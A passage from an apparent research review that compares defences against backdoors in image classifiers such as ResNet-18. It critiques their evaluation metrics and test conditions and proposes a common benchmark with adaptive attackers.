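|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAM | 5,050 task images | Yes | Yes | Reflection, TrojanNet | ShuffleNet, VGG-16, ResNet-18, ResNet-101 | Fidelity |
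| Distillation | 2,500 task or outside images | No | Yes | Patch, blended, label-consistent, SIG, WaNet, input-aware | ResNet-18 | Clean accuracy and attack success, averaged over networks |
| OTBR | Random noise | No | Yes | Seven, including patch, blended, LF and SSBA | PreAct-ResNet18 | Both rates, and the number of cases that meet set limits |
| TrojanDam | 1,100 outside images | No | No | PGD, Neurotoxin, Chameleon, CerP, PFedBA, distributed | ResNet-18, ResNet-34, VGG-16 | Both rates, averaged over the last 20 rounds |
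| BackdoorIndicator | Outside images | No | No | As for TrojanDam | As for TrojanDam | As for TrojanDam |

The published results don't show whether SEAM or distillation is better, though they look like the easiest pair to compare. Both repair a finished network, and both papers include a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, but their main tests have no attack in common. Zhu, Tang and colleagues tried a label-consistent attack in a separate test of ways to evade SEAM, and it still succeeded 9.21% of the time, compared with 1.81% after distillation. However, SEAM had only about 550 labelled images in that test, while distillation had 2,500 unlabelled ones.

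Even results from a single study may not be comparable. Dai and colleagues attacked TrojanDam for 600 rounds in most of their CIFAR-10 tests on a ResNet-18, but for 400 rounds on a ResNet-34 or on CIFAR-100, 300 on a VGG-16 and 200 on handwritten characters. TrojanDam's protection wears off with time, so its very low attack success on the VGG-16 may be partly due to the shorter attack.

### Scores that combine two rates

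Zhu, Tang and colleagues also tested SEAM against Adaptive-Blend, an attack that makes triggered images resemble clean ones inside the network. On a ResNet-18, clean accuracy fell only slightly, from 91.61% to 90.93%, but the backdoor still worked on 21.56% of triggered images. Fidelity, which subtracts attack success from clean accuracy and divides the result by the original clean accuracy, was 75.72%.

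Fidelity is also measured relative to the accuracy of the backdoored network, which can be lower than that of a clean one. The reflection attack on CIFAR-10 left a ResNet-18 with 93.09% accuracy, while the clean network had 96.50%. SEAM's Fidelity of 96.65% in that test would be 93.2% relative to the clean network.

BackdoorBench uses a different combination, the defence effectiveness rate:

$$\mathrm{DER}=\frac{\max(0,\Delta_{\mathrm{ASR}})-\max(0,\Delta_{\mathrm{CA}})+1}{2},$$

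where $\Delta_{\mathrm{ASR}}$ and $\Delta_{\mathrm{CA}}$ are the falls in attack success and clean accuracy. For the Adaptive-Blend test, this gives 88.4% instead of 75.72%. A defence that did nothing would score 50%, whereas its Fidelity would be −8.2%.

DER also depends on the attack's success rate before the defence is applied. If accuracy does not fall, a defence that lowers attack success from 40% to zero scores 70%, while one that lowers it from 100% to 30% scores 85%, even though only the first removes the backdoor completely.

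### What a low attack success rate can hide

A network can stop assigning triggered images to the target class and still misclassify them. Wu and colleagues therefore also measure robust accuracy, the share of triggered images that receive their true class. They found that defences restored the true class most often on CIFAR-10, then on GTSRB, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and they attribute this to the growing number of classes. Task difficulty must be part of the explanation, because a clean PreAct-ResNet18 reaches only 57.81% accuracy on Tiny ImageNet even without triggers. But difficulty can't explain why GTSRB came after CIFAR-10, since clean networks do better on GTSRB.

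An attack success rate can be high even when a network has no backdoor. In Abad and colleagues' experiments, ImageNet networks that had never been poisoned had 0.1% clean accuracy after NAD, which is chance level for 1,000 classes, and an average attack success rate of 50%. Each network probably gave every image the same class, which in half of the networks happened to be the target class.

Abad and colleagues introduce a consistency score, which measures how much the attack success rate under a defence varies between datasets. A defence can get a perfect score even if it makes every network useless. I-BAU had one of the best scores, but its clean accuracy on ImageNet was only 1% to 2%.

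### The ten per cent floor

Counting images of the target class towards the attack success rate makes a clean network appear to have a weak backdoor. Suppose there are ten equally common classes, the network has accuracy $a$ and its errors are spread evenly. The measured rate is then

$$\frac{1}{10}\,a+\frac{9}{10}\cdot\frac{1-a}{9}=\frac{1}{10},$$

whatever the accuracy. Without the target-class images, it would be $(1-a)/9$, or about 1.1% for a network that is 90% accurate.

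BackdoorBench appears to leave out test images that already belong to the attack's target class. Wu and colleagues state that attack success and robust accuracy can't add up to more than 100%, which would be false if an image could count towards both.

As the results on handwritten digits suggested, the federated studies appear to include test images that already belong to the target class when they measure attack success. TrojanDam's lowest success rates for blended backdoors on CIFAR-10 are around 10%, but its rates for source-specific backdoors, where every test image comes from another class, are close to 1%. Coward's final rates follow the same pattern. They are about 10% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100, which match the share of test images in each class.

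A reader can roughly correct for this by subtracting ten percentage points from the reported rate and dividing by 0.9. A reported 28% then becomes 20%, and a reported 10% becomes zero. The correction matters most when comparing a federated defence with one that repairs finished networks, because for the latter a rate of 10% would mean that some of the backdoor remains.

### Averages over the last rounds

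The published averages cover only the last 20 rounds of the 100-round attack, so they don't show when a defence began to fail. With PFedBA, the attack that optimises its trigger, attack success reached about 80% within ten rounds for every defence except TrojanDam. A defence that had kept attack success low for 70 rounds could have ended with the same average.

Dai and colleagues partly solve this by also reporting the round in which attack success reaches 35%, but only for TrojanDam, in experiments that vary its settings. The 35% threshold is also arbitrary, because a backdoor that works one time in five is already useful to an attacker who can keep trying. Plotting attack success in every round for every defence would avoid both problems.

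### How far outside is out-of-distribution?

The formal requirement in the TrojanDam paper is that the outside images and the main task have no class in common:

$$\mathcal{Y}_m\cap\mathcal{Y}_{ro}=\emptyset .$$

CIFAR-100 meets this condition for a CIFAR-10 network, but the two datasets are very similar. Both consist of 32×32-pixel colour photographs selected from 80 Million Tiny Images. They also have some similar classes, such as trucks in CIFAR-10 and buses and pickup trucks in CIFAR-100.

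Out-of-distribution images can differ from the task's images in class or in style, and the published experiments mix the two. CINIC-10 has the same classes as CIFAR-10 but takes many of its images from elsewhere. CIFAR-100 differs from CIFAR-10 mainly in its classes, and traffic signs differ in both class and style. TrojanDam and distillation gave clearly different results with different sources of out-of-distribution images, so a result for one kind of image is weak evidence about another.

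A hospital that wanted to protect a network for reading chest X-rays would have to choose between, say, X-rays of hands and holiday photographs as its outside data. X-rays of hands are probably the closer equivalent of CIFAR-100, but they may be almost as hard to obtain as chest X-rays, which removes much of the reason for using outside data. If only photographs are available, it is hard to tell from the experiments on CIFAR-10 whether they would work. For text, it isn't even clear what corresponds to a change of class or of style.

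### A common test

A useful common test would start with a CIFAR-10 network and several sources of outside images that are increasingly unlike CIFAR-10, such as CINIC-10, CIFAR-100, traffic signs, medical scans and noise. Every defence would get the same number of images from each source. The organisers would choose the sources in advance and publish both the worst and average results, because a real defender can't measure attack success to find the source that works best.

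Equal data budgets have to cover labelled task images as well as out-of-distribution ones. If one defence gets 500 labelled task images and 2,000 out-of-distribution images, its competitor should get the same 500, and so should plain fine-tuning. Otherwise the test can't show whether the out-of-distribution images contributed anything.

Researchers could test the defences that repair trained networks on the backdoored networks available for download from BackdoorBench. These tests should include the blended attack, since Wu and colleagues found that it resisted most defences on all four datasets. Defences for federated learning need a separate test that fixes the round in which the attack starts, how long it lasts and the share of malicious clients.

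Testing each defence with five sources, six attacks, two architectures and five random seeds would require 300 runs. Abad and colleagues' 2,798 successful runs took over 170 days of computing, or about an hour and a half each. At that rate, 300 runs would take about 18 days, though probably much less on images as small as CIFAR-10's.

The test would also need an attacker who knows the defence. Adaptive-Blend, despite its name, is a general method of hiding triggered images among clean ones and makes no use of how SEAM works, so it doesn't meet this requirement. An attacker who controls training could run the defence on a copy of the network and adjust the backdoor until it survives. For defences that use outside images, the organisers would have to run this attack twice, once with an attacker who knows only the method and once with one who also knows which collection the images come from.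 Public collections such as CIFAR-100 are easy to guess, so a defence that works only when the attacker doesn't know the collection offers little protection.
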